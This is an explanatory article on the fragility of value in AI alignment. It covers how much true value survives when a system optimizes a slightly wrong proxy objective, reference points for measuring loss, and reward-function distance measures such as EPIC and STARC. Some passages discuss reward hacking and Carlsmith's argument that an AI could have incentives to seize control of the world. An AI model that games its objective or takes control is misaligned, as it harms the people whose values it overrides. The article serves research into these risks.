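# How much value survives an error in an AI's objective: attempts to measure the fragility of value

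## The claim that value is fragile, and what it would take to measure it

The fragility of value is the thesis in AI safety that a sufficiently powerful AI system could bring about a future worth almost nothing even if its goals were nearly, but not exactly, the ones people would want it to have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated it in the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009).

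Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous rest on the thesis that value is fragile. Hardly anyone expects engineers to specify human preferences without error, so the danger depends on how much value an error loses. If goals that were 90% right produced 90% of the achievable value, imperfect alignment would be disappointing, but if they produced close to none, it would be little better than no alignment at all. Some estimates of AI risk assume the latter. The dispute is over retained value, which is the true value a system achieves by optimizing imperfect goals, as a share of what it could have achieved with the right ones.

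### Yudkowsky's claim and his examples

In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. His reason is that human value has many dimensions, and some are indispensable. If one of these is lost, the future "becomes null" even if everything else is kept. He writes that more than one dimension is indispensable in this way, but that losing some of the others would still leave a future with value.

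In this form, the claim is only that several small errors in an objective would be ruinous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in the essay *An even deeper atheism* that readers often take away a broader claim, that extreme optimization for any slightly wrong objective tends to produce a worthless outcome. The broader claim needs much more evidence because it covers whatever errors training happens to produce, as well as those a writer picks as examples.

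Yudkowsky's argument uses three imagined minds. The first has nearly all of human morality but lacks boredom, and it spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. The second knows which feelings people most enjoy but lacks the idea that those feelings should correspond to anything outside the mind. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third values everything people value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that no one is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this third mind is possible.

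Each of these errors omits one component of the true objective and leaves the rest intact. Without boredom, the objective no longer limits repetition, so the same moment repeated a billion times scores as well as a varied life. Without contact with reality, the objective rewards the sign of a good thing instead of the thing itself. This example is closest to the reward hacking that researchers see in trained systems, where a system earns a high score through a loophole in its objective. Without consciousness, the objective still picks out the right events but drops the condition that, in Yudkowsky's view, makes them worth having.

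Yudkowsky later changed the boredom example from a missing value to one with the wrong weight. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a post for MIRI, describes an alien species that shares almost all of human value but has a much lower setting for boredom. It too might devote most of its computing power to one peak experience, with trivial variations. If so, giving a value the wrong weight can do as much damage as leaving it out, provided the optimizer pushes far enough for the weight to decide the outcome.

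The same post makes a well-known comparison between a goal system and a phone number. A caller who gets nine of Yudkowsky's ten digits right does not reach a person who is 90% like him, and likewise a goal system that is 90% right need not deliver 90% of the value. The comparison assumes the structure it is meant to illustrate. The digits of a phone number work only jointly, and numbers that differ by one digit belong to unrelated people. Someone using an address book with one wrong entry in ten can still reach nine friends out of ten. The two sides disagree about whether human values are more like the phone number or the address book, and the analogy cannot settle that.

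His wording also varies in strength. In *In Praise of Boredom* he lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would destroy "most of the expected value of the Future". "Most" could mean 60% or 99%. In another passage, which Carlsmith quotes, he imagines a 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness and claims that value "falls off rapidly" as the bytes mutate. This example, where the error is random corruption, comes closest to a measurement because one could count the altered bytes and plot the loss, but Yudkowsky gives no rate. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has objected that leaving something out, as his other examples do, is a rather special way for values to differ slightly.

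Yudkowsky also expects some errors to reduce value only slightly, so even on his account the location of an error matters as well as its size. Instead of giving a system a list of good things, designers could give it a procedure for working out what people would want on reflection, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. If two projects both got the procedure right, and one had researchers who were 20% kinder, Yudkowsky would hope for outcomes of about equal value.

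### Divergence, reflection and takeover

Discussions of AI risk often conflate value fragility with other claims. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) separates them. He defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly even after reflection, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will by default be quite low in value by the other's standards. Reflection here means whatever process of thinking things through each agent would accept as authoritative.

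The fragility claim leaves open whether similar minds reach different values when they reflect, which Carlsmith treats as a separate claim. Either can be true without the other. A wide range of minds might converge on the same values, even though any remaining difference would be ruinous. Or reflection might leave people with slightly different values, but one person's ideal future might still suit the others well. Both claims must hold for it to follow that ordinary differences between people would make one person's optimized future nearly worthless to another.

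Carlsmith thinks the basic argument for expecting an AI takeover does not need value fragility. If a system could seize control very easily and without doing anything it objects to, it would have a reason to do so even if a future under human control gave it 99% of the value it could hope for, because it could still gain the last 1%. A system with exactly the right values might also take control, benignly. On this analysis, value fragility mainly concerns what a system does with the world after taking control. Retained value therefore belongs in the part of a risk estimate that covers how bad a takeover would be, and low retained value does not by itself make a takeover more likely.

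The exception is when takeover is difficult and risky, because a system then has to compare what it could gain by taking over with what it would get by cooperating. If value is fragile in both directions, a future that humans optimize is nearly worthless by the system's standards, so it has more reason to attempt a takeover despite the risk.

Carlsmith also gives cases in which fragility fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist is fully satisfied by a universe that another agent has filled with paperclips. People who care mainly about preventing suffering may find a lifeless universe acceptable, since most arrangements of matter contain no suffering. An agent that gives some weight to how things go by someone else's standards will preserve some of what that person values. He thinks neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the abstract arguments yet show where fragility applies.

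### Objectives, proxies and optimization pressure

The true objective is the function that ranks outcomes as the people concerned would want. Nobody can write it out in full, so a system optimizes an imperfect stand-in, called the proxy objective. The difference between the two is the specification error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models this with a set of possible states of the world and two functions, which give the value that humans and the agent each assign to a state.

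In current practice the proxy is often a reward model, a neural network that scores a system's outputs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a common method in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. People choose between pairs of outputs, engineers fit a network to predict the choices, and another system optimizes the scores implicit in those predictions. When an output is unlike any that people compared, its score is an extrapolation.

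Optimization pressure is how strongly a system selects for high proxy scores. Cross and colleagues represent it by a number k. At k = 0, every state keeps its initial probability. As k rises, the average proxy score never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability concentrates on the states with the highest proxy scores.

Experimenters often measure pressure by how far it has moved a system's behavior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of behavior and the old one. This is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. A system that begins with four equally likely options and ends by always choosing the same one has moved by log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The KL divergence doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

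Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes it. Extremal Goodhart is the most relevant variant here, and Carlsmith regards it as the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility. Within a limited range of familiar options, a slightly wrong objective correlates with the true one. Extreme optimization covers a far larger space of options, where the correlation may disappear. If it disappears completely, even the highest possible score on the slightly wrong objective is no evidence of true value, and one should expect the outcome to be worth as much as a random arrangement of matter, which for most people is very little.

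The argument depends on the word "completely". If some correlation survives among extreme options, the expected outcome is better than a random one, though the argument does not show how much better. Carlsmith notes that its defenders need to say far more about when and why the correlation fails. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates the broadest version, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which says that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction.

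### Four quantities that fix retained value

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong, one reader complained that its central claim was "not even properly defined", because Yudkowsky had not specified the space of objectives from which the wrong ones come. The complaint is fair, and the remedy is to write down what the claim is about. Let V be the true value that a system reaches by optimizing the proxy, F the value it could have reached with the true objective, and Z the value that counts as zero. Retained value is then

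R = (V − Z) / (F − Z).

Once Z and F are fixed, R depends on the size and kind of error, the optimization pressure and the set of outcomes the system can reach.

In a toy case from Cross and colleagues, two trains approach a junction and an agent sets two switches. Humans value the setting in which both trains go straight at 0.9, the two settings in which one train makes a needless turn at 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting in which both turn and collide at 0. The agent's proxy assigns the same values, except that it scores the collision at 1.0. The table shows the results of applying one of the paper's optimizers to these values and to some variations on them. The optimizer starts with all settings equally likely, multiplies each setting's probability by e^(k × proxy score), and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The collision counts as zero and 0.9 as full value.

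| Error in the proxy | Pressure | Collision possible? | True value reached | Retained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision scored 1.0 | k = 0 | Yes | 0.50 | 56% |
| Collision scored 1.0 | k = 1 | Yes | 0.49 | 54% |
| Collision scored 1.0 | k = 10 | Yes | 0.26 | 29% |
| Collision scored 1.0 | Unlimited | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Collision scored 0.8 | k = 10 | Yes | 0.66 | 73% |
| Collision scored 0.8 | Unlimited | Yes | 0.90 | 100% |
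| Best setting scored 0.6 | Unlimited | Yes | 0.70 | 78% |
| Collision scored 1.0 | Unlimited | No | 0.90 | 100% |

In every row the proxy is wrong about exactly one of the four settings, yet retained value ranges from 0% to 100%. The size of the scoring error doesn't reliably predict the loss either. Under unlimited pressure, overrating the collision by 0.8 loses no value, because the best setting still scores higher, while underrating the best setting by only 0.3 loses 22%. Once the collision's score passes 0.9, retained value drops straight from 100% to zero. The loss is more gradual at k = 10, which corresponds to a KL divergence of just under 1 bit for the original proxy. A mechanical interlock that rules out the collision makes the worst error in the table harmless.

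The same dependence appears in settings less artificial than the four switches. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, illustrates the effect of the kind of error with two small changes. Putting a minus sign in front of an objective alters about one bit of the specification and yields the worst outcome available, while slightly shifting the parameters of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function moves the optimum only slightly. According to the note, a non-trivial fraction of the approximations likely to end up in real AI systems would be catastrophic, and another non-trivial fraction would turn out well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another kind of error, in which a proxy rewards a useful intermediate step. Even a small reward of this kind can, under some conditions, keep a system at that step forever.

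How much optimization pressure it takes to produce a ruinous outcome is an open question. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which random or simple behavior is safe and only a highly competent system causes disaster. Carlsmith considers an assistant that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly distorted concepts of each, and finds it unclear how hard it would have to optimize before it behaved radically differently from one with the right concepts. The range of outcomes a system can reach also matters, because extremal Goodhart is a bigger problem when the system can search a larger space. Physical limits, safeguards and other powerful agents can all make that space smaller.

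The claim that value is fragile is neither true nor false until someone specifies these four quantities. Even then, the percentage depends on Z. The table counts the collision as zero. If zero were instead set at 0.5, the value that random switch settings achieve, the collision would score −125%, and the agent would have destroyed value that existed without it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes judging such losses against two reference points, the value of the world with no AI deployed and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

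## What counts as zero and what counts as full value

Retained value needs two reference points because the numbers that represent preferences have no natural zero. Suppose an outcome is worth 5 and the best available one is worth 100, so the ratio is 5%. Adding 100 to the value of every outcome leaves the preferences unchanged, but the ratio becomes 105 to 200, or 52.5%. The same problem arises with temperature, since 20°C seems to be twice 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°.

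Fixing both ends of the scale removes the ambiguity and gives the percentage a meaning in terms of gambles. An outcome that retains 5% of the value is exactly as good as a lottery with a 5% chance of the full-value outcome and a 95% chance of the zero-value outcome. Authors choose very different outcomes as the zero.

### Best case, worst case and regret

The obvious ends for the scale are the best and the worst that a capable agent could do. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues define best-case value, V⁺, as what an agent would achieve by following the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, if it knew the true objective and how its environment works. Worst-case value, V⁻, is what it would achieve by following the worst policy with the same knowledge. Both are averages, because the designer is uncertain about the environment and about how to write down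 the true objective.

Regret is the true value lost by following some other policy instead of the best one. Normalized regret divides this loss by the whole available range:

(V⁺ − V) / (V⁺ − V⁻).

Normalized regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of value retained, with the worst policy counted as zero. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a similar scale for the distance between two reward functions. The distance is near 0 if they rank policies in about the same order, near 0.5 if they are roughly orthogonal, and near 1 if they rank policies in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 does not mean that optimizing one function yields half the value as measured by the other.

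Marklund and colleagues reject both the best case and the worst case as reference points for catastrophe. An agent can fall far short of the best case and still leave people better off than they were, so a large shortfall does not show that the agent is harmful. The worst case is what a knowledgeable and malicious agent would bring about, but most alignment researchers worry about harm as a by-product of some other goal. For example, cutting down a rainforest does terrible damage to the animals in it, but they would fare much worse if people set out to torture them.

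The objection to using best-case value is sound for a definition of catastrophe, but it does not apply to value fragility, because nobody can state the fragility claim without referring to a best case.

### Baseline and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues replace these two references with the expected value of the world without the agent, which they call baseline value (V∅), and the expected value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which they call orthogonal value (V⊥). The world still changes without the agent, because people continue to act and usually improve things. An agent that brings value below the baseline has done harm, but so has a robot that knocks over a vase, so a definition of catastrophe must also specify how much harm is required.

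The other end of the scale, zero, is orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The actual world is far from unrelated to them, because people have spent a long time arranging it to their liking and evolved to like some of what was already there, such as oxygen. Many courses of events qualify, so the definition uses the one whose probability distribution has the shortest description in a programming language.

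Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

The right-hand side equals V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥), which is the baseline minus a fraction η of the drop to orthogonal value. The largest η that satisfies the inequality is a natural degree of catastrophe. It measures how much of the benefit of human activity and other favorable conditions the agent has undone.

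V is an expectation the designer could form before building the agent, so the degree does not distinguish a certain loss from a risky one. An agent certain to undo half the benefit has the same degree as one with a 50% chance of undoing all of it and a 50% chance of undoing none.

In a toy example, the world is a grid of 48 by 48 cells that wraps around at the edges, and its state is a single position on the grid. One cell, picked at random, is good and another is bad. A position gains up to 1 point for being near the good cell and loses up to 1 point for being near the bad one, and both effects fade over a distance of several cells. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Past human effort has left the position fairly close to the good cell, and without the agent the position moves one step closer 80% of the time.

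Orthogonal value is zero here, because a trajectory that ignores the location of the two cells is as likely to pass near one as near the other. Baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. No position earns more than 1 point per step, so the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Leaving the agent switched off therefore yields at least 78% of the best case, and an ideal agent could add at most 2.2. An agent that reduced value to 3.9 would count as half a catastrophe, but it would retain at least 39% of the best case, measured from orthogonal value.

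The parameters are arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and orthogonal value is zero because the good and bad cells are symmetric. The definition also fails if the baseline is below orthogonal value, which would happen if people started near the bad cell and, for some contrived reason, made things worse.

This pair of reference points replaces an earlier one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues use contemporary value and primordial value. Contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the true objective. Primordial value is the best that a capable agent can achieve by optimizing an objective that contains no such information. They illustrate the gap with a humanoid robot. If an untrained network controls the robot, it falls over and lies there, which is useless but benign. If the robot were superintelligent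 and maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images, it might rearrange the world.

The later paper drops a closely related reference, the value achieved by a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal, because that value depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. This is an improvement for the study of fragility because the two sides disagree partly about how much damage a powerful agent with the wrong goal would do, and orthogonal value lets a researcher set the bottom of the scale without answering that question first.

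Another common choice for zero is the score of an agent that acts at random. Video-game benchmarks often use this zero and assign 1 to a human player's score. In the building game Minecraft, an agent that pressed random keys would hardly disturb a city, so this zero lies just below the baseline. In an environment where random actions destroy things, it could lie near orthogonal value.

### One outcome on four scales

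Suppose the best case is worth 100, the baseline 10, orthogonal value 0 and the worst case −100. The table shows several outcomes on four scales.

| True value | Share of best case, from orthogonal value | Share of best case, from baseline | Position between worst and best | Degree of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55% | 50% | 77.5% | Better than baseline |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 55% | 0 |
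| 5 | 5% | −5.6% | 52.5% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | −11.1% | 50% | 1 |
| −100 | −100% | −122% | 0% | 1 |

An outcome worth 5 keeps 5% of the best case's value if orthogonal value counts as zero, lies 52.5% of the way from the worst case to the best, and is half a catastrophe. All three descriptions are correct. The agent destroyed 5 units that people would otherwise have had and failed to create another 90, but someone who reads only the 5% figure might conclude that it destroyed 95% of the value in the world.

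The scales also respond differently when the best or worst case changes. If the worst case were −1,000 instead of −100, the same outcome would be 91% of the way from worst to best. If the best case were 10,000, retained value measured from orthogonal value would fall from 5% to 0.05%, while the degree of catastrophe would remain one half. A low retained value can therefore result from either a very good best case or a very bad outcome.

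The degree of catastrophe, η, stops at 1, so an outcome at orthogonal value and the worst possible outcome both count as complete catastrophes. The scale that runs from worst to best is more informative for comparing an empty world with a world full of suffering.

### Dependence on the programming language

The shortest description of a distribution depends on the language used to write it, so orthogonal value could depend on the language too. It does not in the gridworld, because every cell has the same expected reward before the good and bad cells are known, and any trajectory unrelated to those cells is worth zero, however simple or complicated its description is.

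Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft for a harder case. A designer wants one particular city and dreads another, in which every building looks like a giant spider. The game world is a grid of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. Under a uniform distribution, the probability of each arrangement takes only 12 symbols to write in Python. A random arrangement almost certainly contains neither city, which makes it a ruinous loss for the designer but much better than the worst case. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no other distribution written in 12 symbols or fewer could do much better, because describing parks and fine buildings takes more symbols.

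They expect the same result in all commonly used languages. Their appendix supports this by bounding the probability that a distribution can place on any set of states. To compute the bound, take the fraction of programs up to a given length that produce a state in the set, find its largest value over all lengths, and multiply by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the distribution's description. Simple distributions therefore cannot concentrate on states that very few programs produce. But the programs are counted in a particular language, and the factor contains a constant that depends on that language.

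The bound therefore allows a language in which the best possible Minecraft city has the shortest description of all. Orthogonal value could then exceed the baseline, and the degree of catastrophe would be meaningless. The paper calls such languages pathological and leaves open whether there is a fundamental reason why simple states in ordinary languages are rarely desirable. Cross and colleagues face the same problem when they consider how likely a catastrophic proxy is. If simpler proxies are more probable, one can make the probability of any given proxy arbitrarily large or small by choosing a different universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that fixes the programming language.

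Orthogonal value therefore depends on the choice of language unless all unrelated trajectories have about the same value. Even small differences can matter. In the worked example, if the trajectory selected under another language were worth 4, the outcome worth 5 would retain 1% of the best case instead of 5%, and its degree of catastrophe would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. If the trajectory were worth −10, the outcome would retain 14%, and its degree of catastrophe would be 0.25. Stipulating a uniform distribution would remove the dependence on language, but the result would then depend on how one divides the world into states.

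### What "catastrophic" means

The word "catastrophic" is used for outcomes that lie very far apart on these scales. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses it for an outcome at the mild end. The paper studies language models trained to maximize a reward model's score, and describes a failure in which the trained model earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward but has no more true utility than the base model it started from, though not necessarily less. The base model is also a different reference point from baseline value.

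In the earlier paper by Marklund and colleagues, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between primordial and contemporary value. The threshold may be as high as contemporary value, in which case any fall below that starting point is catastrophic. Under their later definition of degree, only outcomes near orthogonal value are the most serious cases.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimization of it drives true value to the lowest level that any state of the world has. That level need not be low in absolute terms. Even if every available state were better than the present, the worst of them would still count as a catastrophe. In one of their models, 0 stands for the worst outcome imaginable, and the actual states may all lie above it. In another, they rescale the true objective so that the worst available state has value 0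 and the best has value 1.

Both groups define a property called "η-catastrophic", but their scales run in opposite directions. Cross and colleagues use η for a ceiling on the true value that remains in the limit of optimization, so a smaller η is worse, while Marklund and colleagues use it for the degree of catastrophe, so a larger η is worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst outcome in the table has a ceiling of 0 and a degree of 1. The outcome worth 5 has a ceiling of 0.525 and a degree of 0.5, but these numbers are close only by coincidence.

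Writers on existential risk use another standard. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, an existential catastrophe can occur without human extinction, for example if a misaligned AI creates a future of near-zero value but conserves humans, much as people have conserved giant pandas.

### Bounded value and value that grows with resources

The best case is also hard to define, because its value depends on how value grows with resources. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets near-term extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, defining the latter as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If value is proportional to resources and about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of full value. On this view, an objective that gets everything right except the desire to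 expand retains almost no value, even though nobody in the resulting society is badly off.

The result is very different if value levels off. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of n well-used galaxies is n/(n + 1). The Milky Way society then achieves about 50% of full value, and the other 20 billion galaxies together add the remaining half. An upper bound on value doesn't guarantee this result. If the bound applies to the whole universe, including any civilizations elsewhere, humanity's contribution may be so small a part of the total that value still grows almost in proportion to the resources humanity uses.

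Formal models often avoid the problem by assuming that value is bounded. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, and the main results of Cross and colleagues concern bounded objectives. But Kwa and colleagues allow true utility to be unbounded, and they prove that under some conditions it can grow without end as the limits on optimization are loosened. There is then no full value to divide by, so the fraction of value retained is undefined. Utility can still be compared with its starting point, and Kwa and colleagues define failure in those terms, as no gain over the base model.

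## Units for the error in an objective

Once zero and full value are fixed, we can state how much an error reduces value, but we still need a unit for the size of the error itself. There are at least seven such units, and a proxy that is nearly perfect in one of them can be badly wrong in another.

A small example lets us compare several of these units. Suppose an AI system can produce 1,000 outputs, with true values of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. A "spiked" proxy scores the worst output at 1 and all the others correctly. A "halved" proxy gives every output half its true value. A "noisy" proxy adds a random error between −0.05 and 0.05 to each true value.

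### Share of states, tolerance, largest difference and correlation

The simplest unit is the share of states to which the proxy and the true objective give different scores. Cross and colleagues use it for finite worlds, with every state equally likely to be drawn. It ignores how much the scores differ, and it makes sense only if both functions use the same scale. Otherwise, doubling every score would count as an error in almost every state, even though it changes no choice.

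In worlds that vary continuously, two functions rarely match exactly, so Cross and colleagues count only disagreements larger than a chosen tolerance. They also let the designer choose how to sample the states. They prove that, however small the tolerance and the share of states allowed to exceed it, some proxy meets both limits and still leads to the worst state.

The largest difference between the two scores of any state is a stricter unit, because a single state can determine it. The loss cannot exceed twice this difference. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, from 1 (a perfect match) through 0 (no linear relationship) to −1 (perfect opposition).

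| Unit | Spiked proxy | Halved proxy | Noisy proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs scored wrongly | 0.1% | 99.9% | About 100% |
| Share wrong by more than 0.1 | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Largest difference | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average difference | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Correlation | 0.994 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Retained value, unlimited optimization | 0% | 100% | At least 90% |

The average difference ranks the three proxies in reverse order of how much value they lose. The spiked proxy has the smallest average error but loses all the value, while the halved proxy has the largest and loses none. Correlation ranks the halved proxy correctly but barely separates the other two, because an error on one output in a thousand hardly affects it, even though an optimizer may choose that output every time.

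### Missing attributes and wrong exchange rates

The error can also be measured as the number of attributes the proxy leaves out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model true value as a function of several attributes and study proxies that include only some of them. For example, if the value of a restaurant agent's work depends on meals served and customer satisfaction, a proxy that counts only meals served omits one of the two attributes.

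This count depends on how finely the attributes are divided. If satisfaction is split into taste, portion size and service, the same agent omits three attributes out of four instead of one out of two. The count also treats all attributes alike, whereas Yudkowsky claims that only some are indispensable.

A proxy can also include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rate. In an example from Cross and colleagues, the true objective is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. One unit of a is worth two units of b to the humans but only half a unit to the agent, so the exchange rate is wrong by a factor of four. How much this costs depends on which combinations of a and b are possible:

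- If a and b can each reach 1 independently, the agent maximizes both and retains 100% of the value.
- If a² + b² cannot exceed 1, it retains 80%.
- If a + b cannot exceed 1, it puts everything into b and retains 50%.

These percentages treat the value at a = b = 0 as zero. Worse rates can do more damage. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent with a fixed budget that can buy ingredients for many cheap meals or a few good ones. With some proxy that gives weight to both meals and satisfaction, the agent will still choose the extreme that sacrifices satisfaction completely.

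### Bits of information

Marklund and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much the proxy reveals about the true objective. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the true objective that comes from learning the proxy. If eight objectives are equally likely to be the true one, identifying it takes 3 bits of information, and a proxy that narrows the possibilities to two provides 2 of them.

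This unit has a practical advantage, because a proxy cannot contain more bits about the designer's preferences than the designer supplied. A dataset of 100,000 choices between two outputs supplies at most 100,000 bits, provided the selection of pairs reveals nothing about those preferences.

Marklund and colleagues prove a minimum for safe performance under unlimited optimization:

bits required ≥ D / p.

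Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and a coin that lands heads with probability slightly above primordial value, the value achieved by optimizing an unrelated objective.

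If the threshold is 0.5 and the second probability is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one course of events might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of them. The requirement could be modest or far too large to meet, depending on two inputs that nobody has measured.

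The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but reward models are useful because similar outputs tend to have similar values. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to known groups of equally valuable outcomes. They argue that the requirement is just as high if everything in a group is attainable under the same conditions. That is doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could nearly always find a way to keep the power on, so if all outcomes with the power on formed one group, p would be close to 1 and the multiplier would almost vanish.

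A proxy with enough bits can still be unsafe, since the true objective with a minus sign in front carries all the information there is. When optimization is weak, even a few bits can be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy within that limit improves on contemporary value, provided that a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behavior. The result requires only some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value.

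### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each step an agent takes from one state to the next. Researchers often test a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show how this test can mislead. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks C above B, the agent still goes to A and looks reliable. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

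Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the reward functions directly. It ignores two changes that never alter which policy is best. One is multiplication by a positive constant. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number to each state and rewards the agent for moving to states with higher numbers. Without discounting, this is like giving an agent 5 points when it enters a room and taking away 5 points when it leaves.

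EPIC removes the shaping from both functions and calculates the correlation ρ between what remains, over a chosen "coverage distribution" of steps. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The same formula gives 0.055 for the spiked proxy and 0.050 for the noisy one, so it inherits the weakness of correlation.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent with the best policy for the wrong reward function has regret of at most

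16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. K must be large enough that neither function's best policy ever takes a step more than K times as often as that step occurs in the coverage distribution. The bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.99, K is 10 and the distance is 0.05. The bound on the loss is then 800, but total reward can only range from −100 to 100, so no policy could lose more than 200.

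Coverage also made distances misleading in an experiment by Gleave and colleagues. They built a reward function called Mirage for a task in which a point must travel around a wall to a goal. Mirage matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. When they measured coverage with random movements, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, a quarter of the distance for a function learned from preference comparisons. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the preference-based function and −5.2 for the true reward. With coverage from an expert's movements, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 only when they mixed random and expert movements, which together reached the remote spot.

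*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned function on steps outside its training data to remove the shaping, and the function's scores may be inaccurate there. The paper proposes a distance that accounts for how the environment works, but it gives no regret bound.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC compares the loss with the wrong quantity, the size of the rewards. Rewards can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same total, so a loss that is small relative to the rewards may be most of the difference between those policies. Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) distances compare the loss with that difference instead, as normalized regret does.

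Besides rescaling and potential shaping, STARC distances ignore changes that leave the average reward for each action the same. For example, an action that always earns 1 could instead earn 2 or 0, depending on which of two equally likely states follows. STARC removes these differences, rescales both reward functions to a standard size, and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order.

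Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small normalized loss whenever an agent moves from one policy to another that the proxy rates at least as highly. They also prove that if the distance is large, some such move causes a large loss. EPIC gives neither guarantee for normalized loss.

The final optimized policy can be good despite the lower bound. In the exchange-rate example, the agent that could maximize a and b independently lost nothing. But if it moved from a = 1 and b = 0 to a = 0 and b = 1, the proxy would rise from 1 to 2 while the true value fell from 2 to 1. STARC takes such moves into account even if an unlimited optimizer would never stop at the resulting policy. The constants in the bounds depend on the environment, and the proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

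In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance, and 0.873 for another version.

### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) uses normalized regret to measure the loss from optimizing a learned reward model, as Marklund and colleagues note.

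If the training examples cover all 1,000 outputs evenly, the spiked proxy has an average error of only 0.001 but a normalized regret of 1, the highest possible. This can happen whenever the system can produce a very bad output whose probability in the training data is lower than the average error that developers accept. The reward model can then overrate that output by the full range of values without its average error exceeding the accepted level.

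Conversely, if every output has a probability of at least p in the training data and the average error is ε, the loss cannot exceed ε/p. This is because the optimizer loses value only when it picks a worse output over the best one, and the error on each of those two outputs has a weight of at least p in the average. For example, with 1,000 equally likely outputs, an average error below 0.0001 keeps the loss below 0.1.

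The guarantee is useless for language because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, so the same limit on the loss would require an average error below 10⁻⁴¹. Any practical reassurance has to come from evidence that a reward model which scores one reply correctly also scores similar replies correctly.

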